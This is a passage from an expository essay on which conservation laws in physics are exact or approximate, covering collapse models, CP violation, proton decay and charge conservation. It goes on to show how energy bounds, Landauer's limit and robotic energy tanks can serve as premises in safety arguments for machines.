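Neither the preparer nor the apparatus loses this energy, and averaging over many runs doesn't remove it. If we count only protons and neutrons, a one-kilogram object would gain about a billionth of a joule a year. At that rate, a kilogram of water would have warmed by about three thousandths of a degree since the Big Bang.

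The random kicks should also make charged particles emit X-rays and gamma rays, which experimenters can look for underground, where rock blocks most cosmic rays. In 2020 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported a search with a germanium detector at Gran Sasso in Italy. They tested a model by Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose in which gravity causes collapse. The model predicts more radiation if each nucleus's mass is concentrated in a smaller space. The detector recorded too little radiation for that space to be smaller than 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. The simplest version of the model predicts about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres in germanium, so the result ruled that version out. In 2022 the Majorana Demonstrator, a germanium experiment in a former gold mine in South Dakota, found no sign of collapse radiation between 19 and 100 kiloelectronvolts.

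Collapse models with weaker or differently distributed collapses have not been ruled out. If an experiment found the radiation these models predict, physicists might assign its energy to whatever causes the collapses, much as Pauli assigned missing energy to the neutrino. They would then need independent evidence for that source.

### Collapse and Einstein's equation

Einstein's field equation has a solution only if the stress-energy of matter obeys the local conservation law. Physicists who treat matter as quantum but spacetime as classical usually write

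G_μν = (8πG/c⁴)⟨T_μν⟩,

where the angle brackets mean the average over the quantum state. Suppose that a one-kilogram ball is in an equal superposition of two places a metre apart. On average, each place has half a kilogram. If the state collapses, one place suddenly has the whole kilogram and the other has nothing, although nothing has crossed the space between them. This breaks the local law, so no geometry can satisfy the equation at that moment.

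Denying collapse doesn't help if all branches share one spacetime. In 1981 Don Page and C. D. Geilker used a quantum event to decide where to put a heavy mass, and a sensitive balance responded to its actual position rather than to the average of its possible positions. If each branch has its own spacetime, the average within a branch still jumps.

Maudlin and colleagues infer that Einstein's equation can't always hold in the world we experience. They suggest treating it like the equations for smooth fluid flow, which work before and after a wave breaks but not during. Their argument depends on gravity responding to the average stress-energy. A full quantum theory of gravity might work differently, although they argue that it must reduce to something like this wherever spacetime looks classical. *A Causal Schrödinger-Newton Theory that Conserves Energy and Momentum* (2026), which also lets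 quantum matter produce classical gravity, accepts that conservation fails at a measurement and regards this as consistent because the theory doesn't require conservation there.

Feng, Marletto and Vedral argue in the opposite direction in *Conservation Laws and the Non-Classicality of Gravity* (2023). They assume that the total average momentum of matter and gravity is conserved, and that a strictly classical field can influence quantum matter without the matter influencing it in the same step. Such a step doesn't change the field's momentum, so the matter's momentum can't change either. But a falling stone does gain momentum, which they take as evidence that gravity isn't classical. The assumption that matter can't influence the field in the same step already contains much of this conclusion. Someone who accepts the argument from collapse could also reject the premise that momentum is conserved.

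### Could the violations add up to dark energy?

Thibaut Josset, Alejandro Perez and Daniel Sudarsky proposed in 2017 that dark energy records past failures of energy conservation. They use unimodular gravity, a variant of general relativity that doesn't require the local law. Its equations can be rewritten as

G_μν + Λg_μν = (8πG/c⁴)T_μν, with ∂_νΛ = (8πG/c⁴)∇^μT_μν.

If energy and momentum are conserved locally, Λ is the same everywhere and acts as constant dark energy. If they aren't, Λ changes by an amount that depends on the violation, and keeps that change after the violation stops. The proposal works only if the violations can be written as the gradient of some Λ, which they can in a perfectly uniform universe.

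GRW-type collapse heating is a poor candidate for the source of dark energy. In these equations, creating energy lowers Λ, but the observed Λ is positive. A violation of energy conservation could therefore explain dark energy only if it destroyed more energy than it created, or if Λ started out positive for some other reason. At today's average density of ordinary matter, the heating over the age of the universe would also be about 10¹⁷ times smaller than the dark energy in the same volume.

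## Which conservation laws are exact, and which hold only approximately?

Energy conservation is hard to test in a single quantum measurement. Some other principles are easier to test because physicists can look for decays that each one forbids. Physicists once trusted mirror symmetry and a related symmetry called CP, but they have since observed decays that violate each of them. They have never observed a change in total electric charge or baryon number (in ordinary matter, the number of protons and neutrons). Even so, most physicists expect charge conservation to be exact and baryon number conservation to be only approximate.

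### Parity and CP

In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang were trying to explain two particles that seemed identical except that they decayed into states of opposite parity. The two could be the same particle if the weak force, which causes these decays, did not have mirror symmetry. Lee and Yang reviewed the evidence and found that physicists had tested mirror symmetry well for other forces but never for the weak force.

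Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues tested it with cobalt-60, which emits electrons in beta decay. They cooled the cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and lined up the spins of its nuclei with a magnetic field. In a mirror parallel to the spin axis, each nucleus spins the opposite way, but an electron that flies upward still flies upward. Mirror symmetry therefore requires equal numbers of electrons along the spin and against it. In January 1957 Wu's group reported that more went against it. For cobalt-60, the number at an angle θ to the spin is proportional to

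1 − P(v/c) cos θ,

where P is the degree to which the spins line up, v is the electron's speed and c is the speed of light. If all the spins line up, electrons at 60 per cent of the speed of light are four times as common directly against the spin as directly along it. The violation is as large as it could possibly be.

Many physicists then hoped that CP symmetry was exact. This symmetry reflects everything in a mirror and replaces each particle with its antiparticle. But in 1964 James Christenson, James Cronin, Val Fitch and René Turlay found that about one in 500 of the long-lived neutral kaon's decays into charged particles produced just two pions, which CP symmetry forbids.

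Kaons and pions are mesons, which consist of a quark and an antiquark. *Observation of charge-parity symmetry breaking in baryon decays* (LHCb collaboration, 2025) reported the first observation of CP violation in baryons, the three-quark particles that include protons and neutrons. The team compared decays of a heavy relative of the proton with those of its antiparticle. They counted about 41,800 decays of the baryon into a proton, a kaon and two pions, and about 38,900 of the matching antibaryon decays, a difference of 3.7 per cent of the total. Part of this difference arose because the collider smashes matter into matter, which makes slightly more baryons than antibaryons, and because the detector, also made of matter, interacts differently with particles and antiparticles. A similar decay in which nobody expects CP violation showed a difference of 1.25 per cent. Subtracting this leaves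 2.45 per cent, with an uncertainty of about half a percentage point, which is 5.2 standard deviations from zero.

CP violation can be much larger than this. The LHCb collaboration cites differences of up to 75 per cent in some meson decays. But the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and their forces apart from gravity, contains far too little CP violation to explain why the universe has so much more matter than antimatter, so there may be other sources that nobody has found.

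Physicists still expect CP combined with time reversal to be an exact symmetry, because any quantum field theory has this symmetry if it obeys special relativity and its interactions are local.

### Why baryon number is conserved

Each quark has a baryon number of ⅓ and each antiquark has −⅓, so a proton, which contains three quarks, has a baryon number of 1. Lepton number is the equivalent count for electrons, muons, taus and neutrinos. *Experimental Tests of Baryon and Lepton Number Conservation* (Takhistov, 2026) describes both as accidental symmetries of the Standard Model. An accidental symmetry holds only because the interactions important at low energy happen not to break it.

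A way of counting shows how this happens. The Standard Model is an effective theory, meaning one that is accurate up to some energy, with unknown physics above that energy entering as small corrections. The corrections are extra terms in the Lagrangian. In the units particle physicists use, each term must have the dimensions of energy to the fourth power. The field of a quark or lepton contributes 3/2 powers of energy, and the Higgs field contributes one. If the fields in a term contribute d powers in all, and d is more than 4, the term needs a coefficient of about 1/M^(d−4), where M is the energy at which the unknown physics appears. In a process at energy E, its effect is then smaller by a factor of about

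(E/M)^(d−4).

Terms with mass dimension d up to 4 dominate at low energy, and the gauge symmetries of the Standard Model allow none of them to change baryon number. The strong force requires quarks to appear in threes or together with antiquarks, and relativity requires the total number of quark and lepton fields to be even. The simplest term that destroys a proton therefore contains three quarks and a lepton. Each of these four fields has dimension 3/2, so d = 6. If M, the energy scale that suppresses terms with d above 4, is very large, the proton will live for a very long time, even though no principle forbids its decay.

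Lepton number can fail already at d = 5, through a term with two leptons and two Higgs fields. This term would give neutrinos a mass of about v²/M, where v is 174 GeV, or 174 billion electronvolts. For M = 6 × 10¹⁴ GeV the mass is 0.05 electronvolts, about the minimum for the heaviest neutrino. But neutrinos could also get their mass in a way that conserves lepton number. To settle the question, experimenters look for nuclei that emit two electrons and no antineutrinos, a decay that would increase lepton number by two. Takahashi and colleagues (2026), who compile the measurements of the Particle Data Group, list a lower limit of 3.8 × 10²⁶ years on the half-life of this decay in xenon-136.

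One set of accidental symmetries is already known to be broken. If neutrinos had no mass, the Standard Model would conserve three separate lepton numbers, one for each of the electron, muon and tau together with its neutrino. Around 2000, experiments established that neutrinos change type as they travel, so none of the three numbers is conserved.

Baryon number is not exactly conserved, even in the Standard Model. In 1976 Gerard 't Hooft showed that a tunnelling effect of the weak force can change baryon and lepton number together. At ordinary temperatures its rate is more than 150 orders of magnitude lower than that of normal weak processes, so nobody expects to see it.

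### How long does a proton live?

Grand unified theories treat the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces as parts of a single force that becomes apparent only at very high energy. They place quarks and leptons in the same families, so very heavy particles can turn quarks into leptons and leptons into quarks. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (Abe, Abe and colleagues, 2026) explains that in many of these theories a proton should decay mainly into a positron and a neutral pion.

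One can estimate the lifetime by counting powers of energy again. The exchange of a particle of mass M contributes a factor of about α/M² to the quantum amplitude for the decay, where α is the strength of the unified force. The rate depends on the square of the amplitude, α²/M⁴. A rate has the dimensions of energy in these units, and the only other energy available is the proton's mass m, so the rate must be about α²m⁵/M⁴. The lifetime is therefore

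τ ≈ M⁴/(α²m⁵).

If α is 1/40, the formula gives a proton lifetime of about 5 × 10³¹ years for M = 10¹⁵ GeV and 5 × 10³⁵ years for M = 10¹⁶ GeV. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out how the quarks move inside the proton.

Experimenters can test such long lifetimes by watching many protons at once. Super-Kamiokande, a detector under a mountain in Japan, is a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water with 11,129 inward-facing light sensors. The latest searches use data equivalent to observing 401,000 tonnes of water for a year. That much water contains 1.3 × 10³⁵ protons, so if M were 10¹⁵ GeV, nearly 3,000 of them would have decayed.

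No search has found convincing evidence of proton decay. Takahashi and colleagues list a lifetime of more than 2.4 × 10³⁴ years for decay into a positron and a neutral pion. This limit is about 500 times the lifetime estimated for M = 10¹⁵ GeV and a twentieth of that estimated for M = 10¹⁶ GeV, so by this formula M must be at least about 5 × 10¹⁵ GeV. Experiments had already ruled out the simplest grand unified theory, which Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974, but theories with a higher M survive.

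Each of these lower limits on the proton's lifetime applies to one kind of decay. Abe and colleagues searched for decay into a positron and two neutral pions and found one candidate, about what they expected from atmospheric neutrinos. Their limit is 7.2 × 10³³ years. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) reports the newest limit, 1.72 × 10³³ years for decay into a positron and a massless particle that leaves no trace. The limit for decay into any combination of particles is only 9 × 10²⁹ years.

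Conservation of baryon number is the main reason that nobody can release the sealed box's rest energy. Nuclear reactions that keep the number of protons and neutrons the same release less than one per cent of it. Antimatter could release more, but someone would have to put it in the box. The experiments show that protons almost never decay by themselves, but don't rule out a way to make them decay. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan independently calculated that a magnetic monopole, a heavy particle that many grand unified theories predict, would cause protons to decay as it passed. Nobody has found a monopole, but relying on baryon number still means assuming that the box doesn't contain one.

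### Electric charge

Conservation of electric charge instead follows from Maxwell's equations and the gauge symmetry behind them. Unknown heavy particles can add terms to the Standard Model that violate baryon number conservation, but as long as the gauge symmetry holds, it excludes every term that would violate charge conservation, whatever the term's dimension d.

The gauge symmetry might itself fail. If photons had a small mass, for example, Maxwell's equations would have an extra term, and charge conservation would no longer follow from them. Physicists therefore generally treat the very strict limits on the photon's mass as evidence that charge conservation is exact, according to *Search for charge nonconservation and Pauli exclusion principle violation* (2022), which also mentions theories in which charge leaks into extra dimensions of space.

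The electron is a good test of charge conservation because it is the lightest charged particle. It could decay only into lighter particles, which are all neutral, so any decay would destroy charge. If an electron at rest turned into a photon and a neutrino, the photon would carry half the electron's rest energy, or 256,000 electronvolts. Borexino, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, looked for flashes of this energy in a large tank of liquid. *A test of electric charge conservation with Borexino* (2015) reports that the electron's lifetime against this decay is at least 6.6 × 10²⁸ years, and nobody has improved on that limit since.

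An electron might also turn into three neutrinos, which would escape unseen. If this happened to one of the innermost electrons of a germanium atom, another electron would drop into the gap and the atom would release 11,100 electronvolts. The Majorana Demonstrator detector found no excess of events at that energy. *Search for charge nonconservation and Pauli exclusion principle violation* gives a lower limit of 3.2 × 10²⁵ years on the electron's lifetime for this decay.

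Charge conservation could also fail without any electron disappearing, if the charge of every electron slowly changed. *Lorentz invariance violation and charge (non--)conservation* uses measurements of the strength of electromagnetism to limit any such change to 3.6 parts in 10¹⁶ a year. This limit assumes that Planck's constant and the speed of light do not change, and that protons and electrons have charges of equal size. Experiments testing whether ordinary matter is neutral support the last assumption, limiting any difference between the two charges to less than one part in 10²¹.

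Physicists are more confident that charge is conserved than that baryon number is, because gauge theories have succeeded in so many other tests. Someone who looked only at particle lifetimes might reasonably trust baryon number more, since the direct limit on electron decay is much weaker than the limit on the proton's favoured decay.

### Black holes and global symmetries

Gravity gives another reason to doubt that baryon number is exactly conserved. The conservation of baryon number comes from a global symmetry, which changes the phase of every quark by the same amount everywhere, and baryon number has no long-range field like the electromagnetic field of electric charge. Many physicists think that no theory of quantum gravity can have an exact global symmetry.

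Suppose a black hole forms from 10⁵⁷ protons and neutrons, about as many as the Sun contains. Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes slowly radiate their mass away. This one would start out so cold that it emitted only low-mass particles such as photons, which have no baryon number. It would become hot enough to emit protons only after its mass had fallen to roughly 10¹¹ kilograms, enough to make fewer than 10³⁸ of them. Almost all the original baryon number must therefore disappear, unless it stays behind in a tiny remnant.

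In 2010 Tom Banks and Nathan Seiberg argued against remnants. If baryon number were exactly conserved, black holes could form with any baryon number and leave infinitely many kinds of remnant with about the same small mass. But the standard formula for a black hole's entropy implies that a black hole of a given size has only finitely many possible states.

This argument does not apply to electric charge or energy. A black hole's electric field and gravity extend far outside it, so its charge and mass can still be measured from a distance, and both must decrease by exactly the amount the radiation carries off.

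Harlow and Ooguri (2018), in *Symmetries in Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, derive a version of the result without following a black hole as it evaporates. They consider anti-de Sitter space, a kind of universe with negative curvature. Physicists have strong evidence that some theories of gravity in such a universe are equivalent to a theory without gravity on its boundary. A symmetry of the interior must then also be a symmetry of the boundary theory, where it can be carried out by acting separately on many small patches. Each patch corresponds only to the part of the interior close to it, so if the patches are small enough, none of them affects a particle at the centre. This contradicts the assumption that the symmetry changes that particle. A gauge symmetry avoids the contradiction because the field lines of a charged particle reach the boundary, where some patch can act on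 them.

The derivation also covers discrete symmetries, such as swapping a field for its negative. *Constraints on symmetry from holography* (2018), a shorter paper on the same result, notes that there was previously no argument against discrete symmetries. It claims the result only for this type of universe, and ours is of a different type because its expansion is speeding up.

Harlow and Shaghoulian (2020), in *Global symmetry, Euclidean gravity, and the black hole information problem*, extend the argument to more realistic theories. They rely on recent calculations in which an evaporating black hole preserves the information that fell into it. They also describe lower-dimensional theories of gravity that don't preserve information in the usual way and can have global symmetries. The conclusion therefore depends on the premise that black holes preserve information.

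The claim has no known counterexample in realistic theories, but it also has no general proof, and Delgado, Englert and colleagues still call it a conjecture in *Gauge It or Break It* (2026). They assume that quantum gravity allows spacetime to change its topology, for example by forming a new hole or handle, and acknowledge that not every approach to quantum gravity accepts this. The claim seems likely to be right, but the evidence is entirely theoretical, since nobody has watched a black hole evaporate.

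*TASI Lectures* (2023) points out that even if the claim is right, it has little practical effect until someone can calculate how badly each symmetry fails. If gravity destroys protons through the d = 6 term, M might equal the Planck energy of 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, at which quantum gravity should become strong. With that value and α set to 1, the lifetime formula gives about 6 × 10⁴⁴ years, more than ten billion times the current limit.

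### Could an unknown force matter in everyday life?

Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that no undiscovered force is strong enough to affect ordinary things. If he is right, it matters less whether such forces would conserve energy. In *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge*, a blog post about presenting his idea to philosophers, he describes it as the claim that physicists completely understand the laws of physics underlying everyday life.

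Carroll starts from what he calls the Core Theory, the Standard Model together with general relativity. It is an effective theory, so it specifies the range of energies and interaction strengths where it should work. Physicists have tested it throughout a range that includes everyday life. Newton's theory of gravity didn't specify such a range, so physicists had less warning of where it would fail.

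In quantum field theory, any new force on ordinary matter needs a new field, whose particles interact with electrons, quarks or photons. Crossing symmetry relates different processes that involve the same interaction, so if a new particle can bounce off an electron, an electron and a positron can collide and produce the new particle and its antiparticle. Colliders would already have produced such particles unless they are too heavy or interact too weakly.

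Heavy particles produce only short-range forces, with a range of about ħ/mc, where m is the particle's mass. For a mass equivalent to 1,000 GeV, the range is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres, thousands of times smaller than a proton.

Low-mass particles could produce a long-range force, but it would have to be very weak. Experiments with sensitive balances have ruled out a new force as strong as gravity with a range of more than about a tenth of a millimetre. Gravity is itself so weak that two one-kilogram weights a metre apart attract each other with less than a ten-billionth of a newton. Forces with shorter ranges could be stronger than gravity and still have no noticeable effect on a person or a machine. Many undiscovered particles may exist, including those that make up dark matter, but they would pass through us with almost no effect.

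Carroll accepts that the argument could fail if quantum field theory is the wrong framework. Influences might be non-local, rather than passing from place to place through fields. Quantum states might really collapse, as in the GRW theory, where energy is not conserved. Or the mind might not be physical.

Some philosophers doubt the framework for other reasons. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) questions whether facts about large things must always depend on facts about small ones. People believe they do because they can see that cloth consists of threads, and because the idea kept working at smaller scales, down to atoms. The paper argues that these intuitions may be unreliable at the far smaller scales of quantum field theory. Cartwright's banknote example gives a similar reason for doubt, since physicists have never derived the banknote's path from the Core Theory.

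These objections don't identify an additional force. Carroll's argument requires only that whatever acts on a banknote also acts on its electrons and quarks as quantum field theory describes, so nobody has to calculate the note's path. The argument seems strong against new forces of a familiar kind, but weaker against the possibility that quantum field theory itself fails. It also covers only the energies at which people have tested the theory. A magnetic monopole, for example, would be too heavy for any existing collider to produce, but one already in the box could still destroy protons there.

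### How large could a violation be?

*Tests of Conservation Laws* (Pich and Ramsey-Musolf, 2024) explains that the Particle Data Group sorts its limits on violations into two groups, one for symmetries such as parity and CP and the other for charge and the baryon, lepton and flavour numbers. Neither group includes energy or momentum. Many of the experiments rely on conservation of both, including Borexino's search for photons with exactly half of an electron's rest energy. There is therefore no comparable standard limit on violations of energy conservation.

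The table uses the limits that Takahashi and colleagues list for baryon number, lepton number and charge. The last column assumes that each violation is as large as its limit allows. A 70-kilogram person contains about 2.3 × 10²⁸ protons and the same number of electrons.

| Principle | Status | Best current limit or measured violation | Effect at human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror symmetry (parity) | Known to fail | As large as possible in beta decay | None that people notice, because the weak force has a range far smaller than a proton |
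| CP symmetry | Known to fail | About one in 500 of the long-lived neutral kaon's decays into charged particles; 2.45 per cent difference in one baryon decay | None that people notice |
| Separate electron, muon and tau numbers | Accidental; known to fail | Neutrinos change type as they travel | None that people notice, because neutrinos pass through almost everything |
| Total lepton number | Accidental | Half-life above 3.8 × 10²⁶ years for xenon-136 | One decay every 120 years in a kilogram of xenon-136 |
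| Baryon number | Accidental | Lifetime above 2.4 × 10³⁴ years for decay into a positron and a neutral pion | One proton lost per person every million years |
| Electric charge | Exact in theory | Electron lifetime above 6.6 × 10²⁸ years for decay into a photon and a neutrino | One electron lost per person every three years |
| Equal size of proton and electron charges | Not guaranteed by charge conservation alone | Difference below 10⁻²¹ of the electron's charge | A one-kilogram object would carry the charge of about 300,000 electrons, and two of them would repel each other millions of times more weakly than gravity attracts them |
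| Energy | Exact in theory where spacetime has a time symmetry, apart from collapse theories | No standard figure | Unknown, though the expansion of the universe would change the energy in a one-metre box by only about 6 parts in 10⁵³ |

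## What can a physical bound guarantee that a detailed model cannot?

Nobody has found a violation of energy conservation large enough to affect a machine, so engineers can use the law as a premise in safety arguments. Such arguments give physical bounds, which are limits on what any system can do, derived from general principles rather than from a model of how the system works.

Safety proofs more often start from a model. An engineer writes down equations for a machine and shows that no motion they allow leads to, for example, a collision:

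if the machine obeys these equations, it never collides.

A physical bound, like the one on the sealed box, has a weaker premise:

if the machine obeys energy conservation and no energy enters it, it can do no more work than the energy it started with.

A worn bearing, a software error or a sabotaged controller can make the first premise false, so that the proof no longer applies to the machine, but none of them can make the machine violate energy conservation. The bound therefore covers mechanisms inside the machine that nobody modelled or even thought of. But the bound can't be very restrictive, because it has to allow whatever the most efficient possible machine could do.

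### A drone with a full battery

Suppose that a drone weighs 2 kilograms and carries a 100 watt-hour battery, which holds 360 kilojoules. If all this energy went into the drone's motion, its speed would be

v = √(2E/m) = √(2 × 360,000/2) = 600 metres per second,

which is well above the speed of sound. If the energy all went into lifting the drone, it would reach a height of

E/mg = 360,000/(2 × 9.8) metres, or about 18 kilometres,

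roughly twice the height of Mount Everest.

These limits are correct but nearly useless, since camera drones of this size usually fly at about 20 metres per second. A model gives a much tighter limit. If the motors can deliver at most 500 watts of useful push, the air has density ρ and the drone has a drag area A of 0.03 square metres, its top speed in level flight is

(2P/ρA)^(1/3), or about 30 metres per second,

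where P is the 500 watts. But the model's limit has exceptions. The same drone falling with its motors off would settle at about 33 metres per second. A smoother casing would also raise the top speed, as would new software that ran the motors at a kilowatt. None of these could get the drone past 600.

Even the limit of 600 metres per second assumes that the drone stays in one piece. If it dropped half its mass and put all its energy into the other half, that half could reach about 850 metres per second. The 360 kilojoules is also only the battery's electrical energy. A complete total must include anything on board that can burn.

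### The boundary premise

The limit on the drone's speed fails if the drone gains energy from outside. A wind of 10 metres per second carries about 600 watts through each square metre, and a glider can climb for hours in rising air without a motor. Strong sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, so a 20% efficient solar panel of 0.1 square metres would add 20 watts, enough to double the drone's energy budget in five hours.

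Energy conservation alone would even allow the drone to fly on heat from still air, since about one and a half cubic metres of air contain as much thermal energy as the battery holds. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out, because no machine can keep turning heat into work if everything around it is at the same temperature. So the bound on the drone depends on both laws.

The drone's limit therefore needs a boundary premise, an assumption about what can enter or leave a region, without which a conservation law limits nothing inside it. With this premise, the bound becomes

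E(t) ≤ E(0) + ∫ P_in dt,

where E(t) is the drone's energy at time t and P_in is the power entering from outside. If at most 60 watts can enter, the drone has at most 576 kilojoules after an hour, whatever the source.

The hedge "if nothing interferes" now applies to what crosses the boundary rather than to the law. This is easier to manage than the hedge on the lift's brake, which requires someone to list everything that might interfere. An engineer who relies on the energy bound needs to limit only one number, P_in, and can do so by blocking or measuring whatever crosses a surface. But the claim that no more than 60 watts can enter is an ordinary claim about walls, weather and people, and it could be false. It is much safer to make about a sealed box in a locked room than about a drone outdoors.

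### Landauer's limit on computing

Thermodynamics also limits how cheaply a computer can erase information. Before an erasure, a memory cell might be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one particular state. This lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, which at temperature T requires heat of at least

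kT ln 2.

Landauer's limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts it at about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. A computer that runs on one kilowatt at that temperature can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second, whatever it is made of.

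Ordinary chips constantly erase bits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, so nobody can tell from the output which pair it was.

Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on about a kilowatt, or roughly 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. By the estimate in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, an operation of this precision erases between 16 and 64 bits, so the chip uses between two and ten million times the minimum energy. Much of that energy goes to moving data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation and at least 10⁻¹²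 joules for sending a single bit off the chip. If all we knew about a computer was that it ran on one kilowatt, we could conclude from Landauer's limit only that it was no faster than several million B200s combined.

Even this assumes that the computer erases bits as it works. A reversible computer, whose inputs can always be reconstructed from its outputs, erases nothing, so Landauer's limit doesn't restrict how many steps it can perform. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* describes reversible computing as the only way around the limit. A cap on total computation would therefore depend on an assumption about how the computer works, which a physical bound is supposed to avoid.

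The limit also depends on a premise about the system's boundary, that T is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat. Refrigerating the chip doesn't help, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves. But a computer in deep space, where the surroundings are at about 3 kelvin, could in principle erase a hundred times as many bits with the same energy as one at room temperature.

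### Passive robots

Robot engineers have used energy accounting to get a guarantee that is more useful in practice. A robot arm that moves smoothly through empty air can become unstable when it touches something. Suppose a controller makes the arm behave like a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, and someone pushes it back 10 centimetres, which takes 0.5 joules. If the software then raises the stiffness to 400 newtons per metre, the arm springs back with 2 joules, of which the motors have supplied 1.5. If this happens at every contact, the arm may bounce harder each time.

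A system is passive if the energy that has come out of it never exceeds the energy it started with plus the energy that has gone in. Walls, springs and unpowered carts are all passive. To see what it takes for a robot to be passive, consider an arm of mass m that moves along a line with velocity v and acceleration a. Its motor exerts a force u, its surroundings exert a force F, friction exerts −bv, and V is the potential energy at position x. Newton's second law gives

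ma = u + F − bv − dV/dx.

The arm's energy, E = ½mv² + V, changes at the rate v(ma + dV/dx), so

dE/dt = uv + Fv − bv² ≤ uv + Fv.

The arm can therefore gain energy only from its motor and its surroundings. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, give the same inequality for an arm with many joints. But the motor, whose power is uv, could keep adding energy, as it does in the bouncing arm.

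An energy tank prevents this. It is a number T in the robot's software that starts at some budget, falls by the work the motor does on the arm, and rises when the arm does work on the motor, so that dT/dt = −uv. If T falls to a small minimum, the software turns off the motor's push. Adding the two rates of change gives

d(E + T)/dt = Fv − bv² ≤ Fv.

The robot is now passive, however the controller chooses u.

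Now let the arm touch a passive object with stored energy W. The object receives power −Fv, so dW/dt ≤ −Fv, and

d(E + T + W)/dt ≤ 0.

The force F has dropped out. The total energy can't grow, so the arm and the object can't keep bouncing harder and harder. The engineer doesn't need to know whether the object is a mattress or a steel beam.

*On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (Califano, Rashad and colleagues, 2022) also cites a proof of the converse, that if a robot is not passive, some passive object would make it unstable. Some engineers conclude that every robot that touches things should be passive. Califano and colleagues note that others disagree, because a real task involves only particular objects, and designing for every possible passive object can make the robot perform worse.

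The tank can also cap the arm's energy. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, prove that if nothing outside pushes on the robot, its kinetic energy can't exceed its initial value plus the usable energy in the tank. They can therefore choose a cap and fill the tank to match, without an accurate model of the robot.

Because the proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its commands, it also works for a neural network. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) multiplies each of a learned controller's commands by a factor γ between 0 and 1, where

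γ ≤ min(P_max/p, T/(pΔt)).

Here p is the power the command would use, P_max is the maximum power allowed and Δt is the length of a control step. Suppose a command would use 20 watts for a hundredth of a second, the maximum is 10 watts and the tank holds 0.05 joules. The power limit allows half the command, but the tank allows only a quarter, so γ is at most ¼. *PaCo-VLA* (2026) applies similar checks to every command, even a random one, in robots whose controllers interpret images and language.

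The guarantee still depends on the tank's recorded energy being correct. Zanella and colleagues show that the software can calculate the work exactly, as torque times the angle turned, if the torque stays constant during each control step and the position sensor is at the motor. The tank then limits the robot's energy whatever the software commands. But if the motor pushes harder than commanded, or an intruder changes the recorded energy, the robot can exceed the tank's limit, though not the energy in its battery.

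### A drone pushes a cart

In *Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects*, Brunner, Giacomini and colleagues (2022) tested an energy tank on a drone with six tilting arms. The drone pushed a cart with a rigid rod, and its controller had no information about the cart's mass or friction.

In one test, the drone had to push the cart over a small obstacle. The target force was 16 newtons, and the software limited the power used to reach it to 1.5 watts. The cart got over the obstacle and the drone stayed stable, although the force never reached 16 newtons. Without the power limits, the drone accelerated so quickly that it became unstable, and the researchers had to stop it. They show only one run of each kind, so the comparison illustrates the method but doesn't measure how reliable it is.

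Enforcing the guarantee can also stop a robot from finishing its task. In another run the tank emptied soon after the drone touched the cart, and the drone stopped pushing once the cart had moved 30 centimetres. Brunner and colleagues found that the drone could become unstable if they set the power limits too high. The proof assumes an idealised robot, without the delays and imperfect sensors of a real one.

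### When the surroundings are not passive

People, powered conveyor belts and other robots can all add energy. If the object that the arm touches has its own power supply P, the sum becomes

d(E + T + W)/dt ≤ P − bv².

The total can still fall if friction removes energy faster than P supplies it. For example, if a person adds 5 watts and friction removes 8, the total falls by at least 3 joules a second. Robot engineers call the energy lost to friction the passivity margin. If P is larger than this margin, the proof no longer rules out growing motion.

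An outside push can also raise the robot's energy above the cap, for example when someone pushes the arm forward after it has used its whole tank to reach the maximum allowed speed. Benzi and colleagues address this by subtracting the energy of the push from the tank and adding damping if the tank is too low. Their method requires the software to know how hard the person is pushing, and they tested it only in simulation.

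Some tasks need a steady supply of energy, and Califano and colleagues give walking as an example. Another part of the control system, called a supervisor, can refill the tank, but then the limit depends on the supervisor's refilling rule.

A robot can be provably passive and still be unsafe. With a million joules in its tank, a passive robot could release enough energy to kill someone in a fraction of a second. Zanella and colleagues point out that an overfilled tank never interferes with the controller, so the proof has little practical value. A smaller tank, filled with only a little more energy than the task normally needs, also works as an alarm, because running out shows that something unusual has happened.

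### Force and energy limits near people

Safety standards for industrial robots already include limits of this kind. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, which sets limits on the force and pressure a robot may apply to a person. Its 2025 standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2, includes these limits for 29 regions of the body. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the 2025 standard also requires companies that install robots to measure contact forces and pressures, which the 2011 edition did not. The new standard also requires protection against unauthorised changes to safety settings, which matters for any limit that exists only in software.

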